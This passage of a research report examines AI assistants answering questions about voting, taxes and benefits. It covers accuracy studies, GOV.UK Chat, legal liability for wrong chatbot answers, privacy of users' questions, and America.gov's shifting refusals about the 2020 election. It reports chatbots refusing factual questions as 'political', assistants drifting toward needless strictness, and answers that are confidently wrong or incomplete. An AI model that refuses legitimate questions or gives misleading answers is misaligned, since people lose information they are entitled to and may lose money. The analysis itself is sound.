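| The same English answers | The same | An inaccurate, outdated or incomplete answer | 29% |
| IFPG, October 2026 | Voting logistics; seven chatbots | An outdated or inaccurate answer | 13.9% |
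| The same answers | The same | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

Excluding incomplete answers, the second and third studies found similar failure rates, 12% and 13.9%. States United found a rate of zero, but its questions were easier, and it tested only products from OpenAI and Google, whose models also did best in June. If de la Fuente and colleagues had tested only those two companies' models, they would have found a failure rate of about 13%, even counting incomplete answers.

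The figures could also shift by a few points depending on how much analysts think a complete answer needs to include. The June study also ran each prompt only once, although a model can give different answers to the same question. The organisations behind the tests campaign or do research on threats to democracy, so they have some interest in finding problems, and the companies have an interest in explaining them away. The June team offers its full dataset to other researchers on request, so they can check its judgements.

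Companies most often object to the settings used in these tests. The June study reached five of its six models through APIs, and those versions may have lacked the instructions and safeguards in the companies' own apps. Google made a similar complaint to Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, and added that the Gemini models Full Fact tested were out of date. In 2024, Meta called an analysis by Proof News "meaningless" because the model tested, Llama 2, was for developers. According to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*, participants in that analysis rated more than half of five chatbots' answers inaccurate.

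The objection has some merit. Companies add features to their apps that an API test can miss, such as Claude's voter banner, and the June test may have been too early to reflect ChatGPT's feed of election data. But API results are directly relevant to official assistants, because a government that rents a model usually uses it through an API and has to supply its own safeguards.

### Tests of news and conspiracy claims

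A company called Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. An answer could fail for bias or sourcing even if every statement in it was true. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, which is still a poor result. But the questions tested news and current affairs, so the figure is weak evidence about whether the same chatbots can explain how to register to vote.

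In a different test, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, questioned chatbots while posing as people who believed conspiracy theories about elections, such as that officials had rigged the voting machines. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that every chatbot disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning. In the June study, models similarly refuted 91% of false or misleading claims in English and endorsed about 1%.

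The chatbots were less reliable on the details. A third of the responses the Brennan Center collected contained a factual error, a third had broken links or misleading citations, and half had at least one of these faults, so about one in six had both. Many of the broken links led to pages from the Department of Justice or the federal cybersecurity agency that, according to Norden, the Trump administration had taken down. A private assistant that relies on official sources can lose them when the government removes pages.

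Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues learned about as much as those who used search engines instead. Following an election procedure is different, because one wrong date can keep someone from voting, but the result is a reason not to assume that people would be better informed without chatbots.

### Benefits and public services

Britain has the largest test of private companies' models on everyday government questions. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) describes how researchers collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages on subjects from benefits to births and deaths. The Open Data Institute and its partners used these pages to produce the 22,000 questions in CitizenQuery-UK, such as "How do I apply for Universal Credit?"

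Computer Weekly reported that the models gave many correct answers, but that quality varied considerably, especially on specialised topics. This fits the American pattern, in which models handled common questions better than unusual rules. An average over 22,000 questions could hide poor answers about uncommon entitlements. People with those entitlements may have the most to lose from a poor answer, and their friends may be the least likely to know the right one.

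The method can test many subjects cheaply, but computer-generated questions tend to be clearer than real ones. People leave out their age, use the wrong name for a benefit or ask about two problems at once. Because every test question has an answer on GOV.UK, the benchmark can detect needless refusals but can't test whether a model declines questions it can't answer, so an assistant that always answers would score better than it should.

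The tested models are also getting old. The institute's tests included GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, both released in late 2025. The last two belonged to their makers' faster, cheaper ranges. By June 2026, the American researchers were testing GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The benchmark's early results are therefore a poor guide to how accurate the best private assistants are at the end of 2026.

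Anchorchange's *Voters are using AI to fact check* describes a smaller British test, in which the think tank Demos asked AI services about three real constituencies in the Scottish election of May 2026 and got misinformation on 34% of the questions. The services invented scandals, gave wrong election dates and told people that they needed identification to vote. Scotland's voters need identification for elections to the UK Parliament but not the Scottish Parliament, so the assistants may have applied the rules of one election to the other. The test covered only three constituencies and included questions about candidates, so the 34% isn't an error rate for voting procedures, but it suggests that assistants get local exceptions wrong outside the United States too.

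### GOV.UK Chat against consumer assistants

In March 2026, the Government Digital Service announced that on questions about government, "GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely-used consumer AI assistants". It did not name the other assistants, give their scores or explain how it had tested them. The claim could be true. GOV.UK Chat searches official guidance for every question it tries to answer, while the June study suggests that private models sometimes skip the search and do badly as a result. But private assistants can read GOV.UK too, and the best of them may now use it just as well.

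The agency's marking could also have favoured its own product. If its assessors held ChatGPT to the standards of published GOV.UK content, they could have marked it down for failing to follow instructions that only GOV.UK Chat receives. GOV.UK Chat's 90% can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 89% on American voting questions, because the subjects and marking rules were different.

Before the wider launch, Ian Murray, then minister for digital government, told The Times that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". Bearing & Course Advisory's *AI is exposing the organisation* objects that a member of staff can ask for more information, look at the person's circumstances or pass a difficult case to a specialist. The objection also applies to tests of private assistants, because people often reply to a chatbot's first answer. A good test should let users ask follow-up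 questions and then check whether they know what to do.

The choice of questions could decide which assistant appears more accurate. Questions written from GOV.UK pages favour GOV.UK Chat, while questions about local services favour an assistant that can search the web. A fair sample would come from questions people ask helplines, councils and advice charities, with personal details removed. It should include questions with no clear answer, and the testers should report results separately for subjects that GOV.UK covers and those it doesn't.

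Testers should then put each question to the finished products several times, on the same days. Independent experts should write the correct answers from the law and official guidance before seeing any replies. The markers shouldn't know which assistant wrote each reply. GOV.UK Chat's recognisable style and GOV.UK-only links make this hard, but testers could remove the links and mark them separately.

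The test also needs a rule for scoring refusals. Suppose GOV.UK Chat and a private assistant each receive 1,000 questions that GOV.UK covers. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of them, and 90% of those answers are fully right, matching the agency's published results. The private assistant's figures are invented for comparison.

| | GOV.UK Chat | Private assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate answers | 792 | 850 |
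| Flawed answers | 88 | 150 |
| No answer | 120 | 0 |
| Accuracy when it answers | 90% | 85% |

GOV.UK Chat has the higher accuracy score, but the private assistant gives 58 more people a fully accurate answer and 62 more people a flawed one. The score alone therefore doesn't show which is better. If a flawed answer does as much harm as an accurate one does good, GOV.UK Chat is very slightly better, and its advantage grows as mistakes become more harmful. So the private assistant might be the better choice for finding out how to replace a lost document, and GOV.UK Chat for checking a tax deadline with a large penalty.

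Such a test would be practical, since testers would need roughly 700 questions for each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 85% accuracy. That is about half as many as the British agency reviewed from its app pilot. In the United States, Stanford University describes a planned audit that would compare a voter assistant built on selected sources with leading models on accuracy, neutrality and willingness to answer. In the team's earlier experiment with 2,474 voters, users rated its AI voter guide as accurate, and the audit would add a check of the answers themselves.

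Claude's own app would be the most useful private assistant to compare with GOV.UK Chat, because both run on Claude models. If testers used the same version in both, any difference in the results would come mainly from the choices the government and Anthropic made in deploying it. A comparison with ChatGPT would matter more to the public, since far more people use it, but it would mix the effects of the government's choices with those of a different model.

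## Who answers for a wrong or self-serving answer

Even the most accurate assistant will sometimes be wrong, and a person who loses money by following it will usually bear the loss, whether a government or a company runs it. A British public body occasionally has to stand by its wrong advice. The American government almost never has to pay money that a statute withholds, whatever its staff told the claimant. Companies lack that protection, but the best-known ruling against one concerns an airline that misdescribed its own fares. An AI company that misdescribed a tax rule would probably have better defences.

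### A gift and a tax bill

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that helps people who can't afford a tax adviser, tested GOV.UK Chat in May 2026. The group asked whether someone who gave a house to their sister would owe capital gains tax, a tax on the rise in an asset's value. The chatbot said no tax would be due, according to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). But the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver can owe tax on a profit they never received.

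Suppose a woman relied on that answer and gave the house away. HMRC, the tax authority, later sends her a bill for £12,000 in tax and a £1,800 penalty for carelessness. She owes the tax whatever the chatbot told her, although she might have kept the house if she had known about it. She can contest the penalty by arguing that it wasn't careless to trust the government's own app.

The chatbot did better on some of LITRG's other questions. It correctly explained that £5,000 of bank interest did not by itself require a tax return, and it mentioned other reasons someone might need to file one. But when a pensioner with a £33,000 pension asked about repaying the winter heating payment, it began with a confident no. The right answer depends on whether total income exceeds £35,000, which the chatbot suggested checking only further down. LITRG thought the tax answers were less accurate than the 90%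 the Government Digital Service reports for all topics, though LITRG's sample was much smaller. It advises users to read the whole answer, follow the links and take screenshots, and reminds them that the taxpayer remains responsible for complying with the rules.

### What the terms of use leave her

The terms of GOV.UK Chat already make the woman responsible for checking its answers. In the general terms of the GOV.UK app, which also cover the chatbot, the Government Digital Service says that it does not publish advice and that users should get professional advice before acting on the content. It excludes liability for losses caused by negligence, including lost benefits and savings. It accepts that it may still be liable for fraudulent misrepresentation, death or injury caused by its negligence, and anything else the law does not let it exclude.

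Other official apps have similar terms. Scotland's government app is not an AI assistant, but mygov.scot's *Terms and Conditions* limits any remaining liability to £100.

The instruction to get professional advice is hard to reconcile with one of the main arguments for official assistants, that they help people who can't pay for such advice. Tax Adviser magazine criticised the same wording on GOV.UK, noting that HMRC's Charter promises "accurate, consistent and clear information", while the disclaimer doesn't guarantee that the information is accurate, current or complete.

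The woman can't appeal against the chatbot's answer either. The Government Digital Service states in its official record of GOV.UK Chat that the tool makes no decisions and only summarises guidance. That is legally correct, but she relied on the summary to make a decision.

A disclaimer mainly protects the government from claims for compensation. It does not automatically defeat a taxpayer's request for a court to stop HMRC from acting unfairly, but the court could treat the warnings as a reason she should not have relied on the answer.

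### When a British public body has to keep its word

Lawyers call this second kind of claim legitimate expectation. If a public body says it will do something, a person who has reasonably relied on that statement should be able to hold the body to it unless there are good reasons why not, according to *Aozora GMAC Investment Ltd*, a note on a tax case by the law firm RPC.

HMRC takes a narrow view of when its wrong advice binds it. *ADML1200*, a page of its staff manual, starts from the position that such advice is not binding, because Parliament has told HMRC to collect the correct amount of tax. According to the manual, a court would intervene only if applying the strict law would be so unfair that it amounted to an abuse of power, and HMRC expects such cases to be exceptional. Tax Insider's *When HMRC gives wrong advice* reports that HMRC has since updated its public statement on the subject.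 In the update, HMRC agrees to stand by a wrong statement if taxpayers could reasonably expect to rely on it and going back on it would be very unfair.

A 2023 benefits case suggests how strong the facts may need to be. *Note on R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023) describes the case and was published by Public Law Project, the charity that represented the claimant, K. She was a working single mother who cared for two disabled adult sons. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid her extra Universal Credit for the younger son, although his type of apprenticeship made her ineligible for it. K had given the department all the details and repeatedly asked whether the amount was right, and officials told her it was. Eighteen months later, the department told her it had overpaid her £8,623.20, and then decided to recover the money.

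The High Court held that K had a legitimate expectation of keeping the money, even though the officials had misunderstood the law. It could do so because the DWP is allowed, but not required, to recover overpayments, so letting K keep the money did not contradict the statute.

The woman who gave away her house has a weaker case than K. HMRC has much less freedom to forgo tax than the DWP has to forgo a debt. She also asked only once, while K asked repeatedly. Her answer came from software run by the Government Digital Service, not from an official at HMRC, which is now demanding the money.

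It isn't clear what kind of statement a chatbot's answer is. HMRC's *ADML1100* separates advice on a customer's own case, which staff give in writing, in person or by phone, from published guidance. An AI answer responds to one person's question, like a phone call, but a model generates it from published pages and no official approves it. If a court treated it as published guidance, the test would be strict. Mondaq's *HMRC's guidance* explains that, since a 2019 Court of Appeal ruling, a statement has to go beyond HMRC's opinion about the law, for example by setting clear limits within which taxpayers are safe or by stating outright what the law is. "No tax will arise" sounds like an outright statement, but HMRC could argue that the statement wasn't its own.

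She would also need to show that she gave the full facts. The child poverty charity CPAG warns that the defence fails in benefit cases if the claimant caused the overpayment by leaving out or misstating a fact. Yet the Government Digital Service makes users of GOV.UK Chat agree not to enter personal data, while LITRG tells them to give as much information as possible. Someone who follows the official instruction cautiously could lose her case because she left out the detail that decides it.

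Even people with a strong case may never get a ruling. K had to go to the High Court because the benefits tribunal had no power to cancel the debt. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v IL (ESA)* (2025), the Upper Tribunal confirmed that her victory did not change this, and that claimants can appeal to a tribunal only over the size of such an overpayment. A High Court case can easily cost more than the sum in dispute. The alternative is to ask the department to waive the debt. In 2020–21 it recorded 337,000 Universal Credit overpayments that were its own fault and waived about ten.

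Spicker's *Discretion in overpayment recovery* describes an older, more lenient rule under which claimants had to repay only if they had misrepresented or failed to disclose an important fact. The general power to recover dates from 2013, so Parliament could restore the old protection without waiting for the courts.

The woman's best hope is to escape the £1,800 penalty, and she might still owe the £12,000. LITRG's *Finding tax information on GOV.UK* recommends keeping a dated copy of any official guidance, because it could help a taxpayer argue against a penalty. In a 2018 case described in Tax Adviser, HMRC penalised Mark Beardwood, who had relied on incorrect official guidance, and he had to go to a tribunal to clear himself.

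K's screenshot matters more than it would for an ordinary web page. The National Archives keeps snapshots of GOV.UK going back to 2012, so a taxpayer can often recover old guidance, but those snapshots don't include a chatbot's answers. The Government Digital Service keeps its own copy of the answers for 12 months, but K's debt came to light after 18.

### The American rule

Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, received a disability pension that he would lose if he earned too much. As the US Supreme Court recounts in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist told him the old rule, under which he would lose the pension only if he earned more than 80% of his former job's current pay in two consecutive years. Congress had changed that to a single year in 1982. The specialist also gave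 him an official form that was out of date. Richmond took overtime as a school bus driver, went over the limit in 1986 and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

AI assistants make this kind of mistake when they retrieve an outdated page. Richmond lost his case even though an official source had given him the wrong information in writing.

Richmond had argued for estoppel, a rule that stops someone from going back on a statement after another person has relied on it. The Court replied that, under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only as Congress has authorised by statute, and this statute denied him the payments. If officials' advice could override the statute, an administration that disliked a benefit cut could tell people that the cut did not apply to them. The same reasoning fits America.gov, because if its answers could override a statute, a president could increase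 spending by editing its system prompt.

Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called the constitutional argument a red herring. He argued that Congress appropriates money for whole programmes, not for each payment, so the question was which rules should govern the pension. The majority's reasoning is the law, though his objection has merit.

A claim for damages would not have helped Richmond either, because the statute that lets people sue the federal government for its employees' wrongs excludes misrepresentation, whether careless or deliberate. The Court did not decide whether estoppel could ever work when no payment from the Treasury is involved. *209. Estoppel*, from the Justice Department's archived manual, gives the general rule that people can't use estoppel to stop the federal government from enforcing public laws, even if they suffer hardship. An American in the same position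 as the woman with the house would therefore have little chance of escaping the tax.

Congress can make exceptions, and in 1989 it made one for Social Security. If someone fails to apply for a benefit because the agency misinformed them about their eligibility, the agency can treat them as having applied on the day of the mistake, or on the day they became eligible if that was later. This is a good model for official assistants, because the claimant gets only what the law meant them to have. But the text quoted by the US Supreme Court covers misinformation from "any officer or employee" of the Social Security Administration. A chatbot is not an officer or employee, and America.gov is not that agency's service, so Congress would probably need to amend the wording to be sure it covered the agency's own chatbots or America.gov.

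The Court also reasoned that liability would produce "not more reliable advice, but less advice", because agencies would cut back what they told the public, and people who can't afford a lawyer would lose most. It thought it unrealistic to expect perfection from hundreds of thousands of employees, whereas a government can test and correct a single official assistant. But one faulty answer from an assistant can reach thousands of people before anyone notices, so the cost of honouring it could be much larger. An operator worried about that cost could reduce the risk by having the assistant refuse every question about tax.

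### If a company had given the answer

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page on which Air Canada ruled out applications made after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused it.

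In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated a chatbot's wrong answer as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

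In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Sookman (2024) sees the ruling as a modest extension of older law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling does not bind other courts. The airline also defended itself poorly. It gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal had little reason to think the airline had been careful.

Suppose ChatGPT, rather than GOV.UK Chat, had told the woman that her gift was tax-free. She would still owe HMRC the £12,000, but she could try to recover her loss from OpenAI. She could show that the answer was false and that she acted on it. It would be harder to show that OpenAI owed her a duty of care and had been careless. Air Canada was describing its own fares to its own customer, whereas OpenAI would be describing another body's rules, perhaps to someone who pays nothing. OpenAI could also produce test results to show that it had taken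 care, and argue that no language model is free of errors.

An AI company's terms of use would matter too. Air Canada relied on its contract but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, so the ruling leaves open whether better-prepared terms would have protected it. An AI company would be sure to submit its terms. A term that tells users to check important answers can limit what the company owes and serve as evidence that the user should not have relied on the answer. Consumer law may prevent a company from enforcing an unfair term, but how much it does so varies by country.

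The airline's chatbot has more in common with GOV.UK Chat than with ChatGPT, because the airline's chatbot and GOV.UK Chat both explain their operator's own rules and link to pages that operator controls. Lynch, in *AI no substitute for robust and inclusive public services*, connects the airline case to New Zealand's official assistant, GovGPT, and names liability for errors as a significant concern. If courts applied the tribunal's reasoning to governments, "check the linked page" would be a poor defence. A better defence would be that a tax authority has to collect what Parliament has imposed, whereas an airline is free to refund its own money.

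| | GOV.UK Chat | An official assistant in the US | A private assistant in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tax | She owes it unless collecting it would be exceptionally unfair | She owes it | She owes it, but can sue the company for her loss |
| The penalty | She has a fair argument if she saved the answer | *Richmond* does not settle the question | She has a weaker argument, because the source was not official |
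| A benefit she never claimed | She can complain or seek a discretionary payment | Congress has to provide a remedy, as it did for Social Security | She can sue, if she ever finds out |
| The main obstacle | HMRC's duty to collect the right amount | Statutes override officials' statements | Duty of care and the terms of use |

### Remedies outside the courts

Small losses rarely justify a lawsuit, so complaints, audits and publicity matter more in practice. LITRG suggests starting with a written complaint to HMRC. HMRC's *BIM00520*, another page for its staff, says that a small number of claims about misleading information reach the Parliamentary Ombudsman each year. For a £1,800 penalty, this route is more realistic than the High Court.

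Political remedies can correct a service for everyone, but they are slow. In New York, almost two years passed between the first press reports about the MyCity chatbot and its closure, with a critical audit and a mayoral election in between. The closure did nothing for any business owner who had already followed the chatbot's advice.

Published tests can also lead a company to act, as when Microsoft said it had improved Copilot. But public auditors normally have no authority to inspect a company's systems.

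Records requests give the public another power over official assistants. The Freedom of Information Act applies to the GOV.UK app, as stated in the app's terms, so anyone can ask for error reports or test results, although the government may withhold some of them. Such laws generally cover public bodies but not private companies.

In the United States, the equivalent law gives agencies 20 working days to respond, but *FOIA's Future* (Baron and Wilczek, 2026) shows that requests can take much longer. Federal agencies received more than 1.5 million requests in the 2024 financial year, and their backlog reached 222,328, about three times its level in 2012. In one case, an agency told a court that it would need 55 years to process a request. A journalist who asks for America.gov's records might not receive them while the service is still running.

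The woman can ask for her own conversation more easily. The Government Digital Service recognises users' right to a copy of their personal data, and British data protection law gives her a similar right against a company. She has to ask before the operator deletes the record.

### When the adviser is also the other side

In tax, benefits and immigration, the state that explains the rules also collects the money, pays the claims or decides who may stay, so it can gain from an answer that is correct but incomplete. HMRC tells its staff that their duty is to explain how it thinks the law applies, not to advise customers on how to arrange their affairs. A private tax adviser would ask the woman whether she had ever lived in the house, since that can reduce the tax, and whether she could delay the gift. An official assistant that followed HMRC's rule would explain the charge without raising either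 point.

There is a good reason for this restraint. HMRC warns on the same page that people often leave out a fact because they don't know it matters, and that anyone who advises them without it may mislead them. But the restraint means that an official assistant, however honest, can't replace someone who is on the user's side.

Two American law professors, Blank and Osofsky (2023), looked for this problem in the US government's automated guidance. They focused mainly on Emma, the immigration agency's chatbot, and the Interactive Tax Assistant of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which asks taxpayers a series of questions before giving an answer. They found that Emma simplified technical information, answered questions too narrowly and left out guidance on how officials use their discretion. Some of the tax tool's answers were consistent with the law, while others simplified it in the taxpayer's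 favour.

In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) use the title term for cases where the government presents the law as clear and simple without pointing out the underlying complexity or changing the law to remove it. According to a summary of their work in The Living Library, the results sometimes benefit the government and sometimes taxpayers. They recognise that plain explanations help people understand the law and help the IRS collect revenue, but they worry that simplification also hides the real rules and can treat taxpayers unequally. For instance, someone with an accountant is more likely to hear about an exception that the official tool left out.

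An answer that is too generous can still hurt the user. In *Exceptional Cases*, a response to the two professors' book, Cauble (2025) repeats their example of a graduate who uses the IRS tool to find out whether she can deduct the cost of a business degree. If the answer is a mistaken yes, she may pay for the degree and then lose the deduction. Cauble adds that people in her position have limited ability to seek legal relief.

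Answers that are too strict worry people less because they cause fewer disputes. The woman with the house found out about her mistake when the bill arrived. If an assistant wrongly discourages someone from claiming a benefit, that person may never find out, and the government keeps the money. An operator that investigates complaints will therefore mostly find the errors that cost the state money, and could unintentionally make its assistant steadily stricter.

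There is no good evidence that GOV.UK Chat favours the Treasury. The two faulty answers that LITRG found both told people they had nothing to pay. Two answers are too few to show a pattern, but the operator could settle the matter by having its reviewers record whether each error favours the state or the user. If errors in the state's favour were much more common, the public would have reason to distrust the assistant on money questions, even if its overall accuracy was high.

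The American research also describes an older kind of tool. *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*, by the legal scholar Lawsky, explains that those programs used what people typed to choose between prewritten texts, so an official could approve every sentence in advance. GOV.UK Chat can simplify the law a second time, because its language model shortens pages that departments have already written in plain language. LITRG already finds some of the GOV.UK pages themselves over-simplified or inaccurate.

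Blank and Osofsky (2025) argue in *Automated Agencies* that the tools' convenience is a real benefit, but that agencies often make the risk of misleading people worse. In a post for a Yale legal blog, they argue that people should have "certain legal protections" when automated systems lead them astray. The cost would depend on the protection. Cancelling penalties for anyone who relied on an official answer in good faith would cost little, and the person would still owe the tax. Backdating a late claim would cost more, but the claimant would receive only what the law had intended. Honouring every wrong answer in full would face the objection from *Richmond*, because whoever controlled the assistant would then control public money.

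A private assistant has no stake in whether someone pays their tax or a migrant gets a visa, so it can suggest ways to reduce a bill or challenge a refusal, which an official assistant may decline to do. Its maker has commercial interests, but on these questions they seldom coincide with the state's. This is one of the better reasons to keep private assistants available even where an official one works well.

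### What the question reveals

Someone might reasonably ask a government assistant, "I earned £4,000 in cash last year. Do I have to declare it?" If they then declare nothing, the question is close to a confession. GOV.UK Chat's filter for personal data would not catch the question. Questions about an expired visa, or about a partner who has moved in with a benefit claimant, carry the same risk.

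GOV.UK Chat links each user's conversations through a code tied to their sign-in. LITRG notes that users do not have to verify their identity to use the chatbot, so some accounts may contain little more than an email address. Others belong to people who have verified their identity to use another service. Clearing the history on a phone does not immediately delete the conversation from the government's servers.

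The agency's October 2025 privacy notice rules out selling the data or sharing it for marketing, but allows sharing where the law requires it, such as under a court order or to prevent fraud or other crime. Undeclared income can be fraud, so the notice does not clearly prevent HMRC from obtaining the cash question. At that time, the agency's record listed no data-sharing agreements, and only authorised members of its AI team could read the conversations. Freelance Informer's *Self-employed* reported in June 2026 that the agency still kept the conversations for 12 months. It also said that other departments could receive data to monitor dangerous or malicious use, which goes further than the earlier notice.

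Using a private assistant does not keep a question secret, because the company may keep a record and a court can order the company to hand it over. A person's account with a company may also reveal far more, because it can hold questions about their health, work and relationships as well as tax. Ross Martin, the information service for tax advisers, warns its readers that entering a client's data into a public AI tool probably breaches confidentiality unless the client has agreed. The warning covers both official and private tools.

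When an agency wants a company's records, the company can demand a legal basis, challenge the request in court or tell the public about it. If the Government Digital Service holds the record, the same government makes and receives the request, and the user may never learn of it. Anthropic could not object on the user's behalf, because it has no access to GOV.UK Chat's conversations. An official assistant therefore needs a stricter rule than a private one, ideally a law that bars agencies from using people's questions against them except in narrowly defined emergencies. Without such a rule, the people who most need to know whether they are breaking the law have a reason not to ask.

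Public bodies already make different choices about records. Croydon Council in London anonymises conversations with its AI assistant and deletes the transcripts after 28 days. Buckinghamshire Council's *Privacy for our AI Chatbot and Webchat* allows the council to keep a person's name, contact details and sometimes the full conversation, along with an AI system's judgement of whether the conversation's tone was positive, neutral or negative.

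Croydon's policy protects privacy better, but it would leave a resident without an official record in a dispute a year later. An assistant could avoid this conflict by giving each user a dated, digitally signed copy of the conversation, then deleting its own copy within weeks. The signature would prove that nobody had altered the user's copy. The woman with the house would have her evidence, and HMRC would see the conversation only if she chose to produce it.

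## How governments can shape what assistants say

America.gov is the clearest example so far of how quickly an official assistant's answers can change. When it opened on 29 September 2026, it told reporters that Joe Biden had won the 2020 presidential election, which President Trump claims he won. Before Trump had finished speaking at the launch, the chatbot had begun refusing to say who won. The next day it answered some people and refused others.

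### The site and the order behind it

The National Design Studio, an office Trump created in August 2025, spent a year building America.gov with the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site. *America.gov Is Live. Here's What It Can (and Can't) Do* (Kniep, 2026) describes a search bar that returns the steps to follow, the documents to gather and links to federal pages. Users can also upload an official letter and ask what it means. The site uses two models, Gemini and Grok, and the public doesn't know which one handles a given question.

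Robles (2026) reported in *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* that Trump signed an executive order at the launch requiring agencies to connect many of their services to America.gov. According to Kniep, the order covers any federal service that more than 100,000 people use in a year. The budget office has 90 days, until 28 December, to tell agencies how to comply. News Facts Network's *Trump Launches America.gov as AI Gateway to Federal Services* (2026) adds that the order also covers Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, but excludes tax filing and Defense Department systems. Agencies must keep their phone, mail and walk-in services, so nobody will have to depend on the chatbot alone.

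For now, America.gov mostly sends people who want to file a form to the agency's own website. From early 2027, the government plans to let people apply for passports and Medicare on America.gov itself, and the State Department wants most passport applicants to use it by the end of that year. The chatbot could then reach a very large audience, because people would visit the site to apply for passports regardless of what they thought of the chatbot's answers.

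The order's reported terms do not address political questions, but a separate federal policy calls for "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral models, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).

### Two days of changing answers

The Associated Press asked the America.gov chatbot about subjects on which Trump often makes claims, for a report ABC News carried as *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). The chatbot replied that official sources show no fraud widespread enough to change the 2020 result. It said the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that Trump had already been elected twice. It called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, a name Trump has tried to replace with "Department of War". It attributed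 recent warming largely to greenhouse gases from human activity. It listed three earlier presidents who had turned down their salaries, although Trump had just told the launch audience that he was the first.

The chatbot was therefore answering from government sources, as its makers had promised. If anyone had tried to tune it in the president's favour before the launch, the attempt had not worked well.

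While Trump was still speaking, the Associated Press (AP) asked about the 2020 election again, and the chatbot said it couldn't answer "political questions". It said the same when asked whether Trump had faced impeachment or felony convictions. The AP doesn't report having asked those two questions earlier, so the chatbot may have refused them from the start. Katz (2026), in *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*, also reported that the chatbot stopped answering the election question that afternoon.

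The answers then stopped following any simple pattern:

| When | Who asked | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, around the launch | Associated Press | Found no fraud that changed the 2020 result |
| 29 September, during Trump's speech | Associated Press | Refused to discuss the 2020 election |
| 29 September, afternoon | Marc Elias, an election lawyer | Answered questions about Trump and voting |
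| 30 September, about 9:15am | Avery Lotz of Axios | Refused to say who won in 2020 |
| 30 September | A colleague of Lotz in Arkansas | Named Biden as the winner |
| 30 September | Agence France-Presse | Refused a question about election fraud, but rejected Trump's claim about inflation |
| 30 September, late afternoon | Lotz again | Named Biden as the winner |

Elias, who founded the voting-rights site Democracy Docket and often opposes Trump in court, wrote there in *Even Trump's AI won't back his election lies* that the chatbot was more truthful than anyone working for the president. The chatbot had already refused to answer questions from the Associated Press when Elias tried it, but he asked different ones.

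*US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report carried by The Straits Times, also quotes the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas. The institute found that the chatbot's answers on its first day generally drew on evidence from government records, even when those records contradicted the administration.

### Four possible explanations

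A change to the system prompt or a guardrail fits the timing best, because the chatbot went from answering to refusing in the middle of a launch event, and a deployer can make such a change in minutes. CNN's fact checker, Daniel Dale, thought the administration appeared to have altered the chatbot, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). Some headlines went further and blamed the White House for the refusals. Fortune used such a headline for the Associated Press story (Weissert, 2026), *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, but the story itself reports only that the site began modifying its answers.

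On Wednesday the chatbot refused only some users, and by late afternoon it was naming Biden again. An order to stay off the 2020 election would explain this only if someone had reversed the order or applied it to only part of the system.

Chance could explain the mixed replies. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different replies. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel agency, told Lotz that politically charged factual questions may be right at the limit of what the model treats as too political. It might then answer one time and refuse the next. Wording would matter too, and Lotz's colleagues found that different phrasings sometimes got different replies.

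But chance alone doesn't explain why several newsrooms got answers first and refusals later. If the chatbot had always refused the election question half the time, the probability that six separate attempts would all get an answer would be 1 in 64.

Using two models could produce the same mixture of answers and refusals if either Gemini or Grok tends to answer the question and the other tends to refuse it. This would explain the change during the launch only if the site also began sending more questions to the model that refuses, perhaps because of heavy traffic.

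The site reused some answers for up to two hours, which complicates all the other explanations. It could have kept repeating a stored refusal after the cause was gone. Six reporters might also have received copies of a single reply, which would make the early answers look more consistent than they were and invalidate the calculation above. But storage can't have produced the first refusal, since the system has to write a reply before it can store it. If the two-hour limit held, storage also can't explain why the reporter in Arkansas got an answer on Wednesday, long after the refusals had begun.

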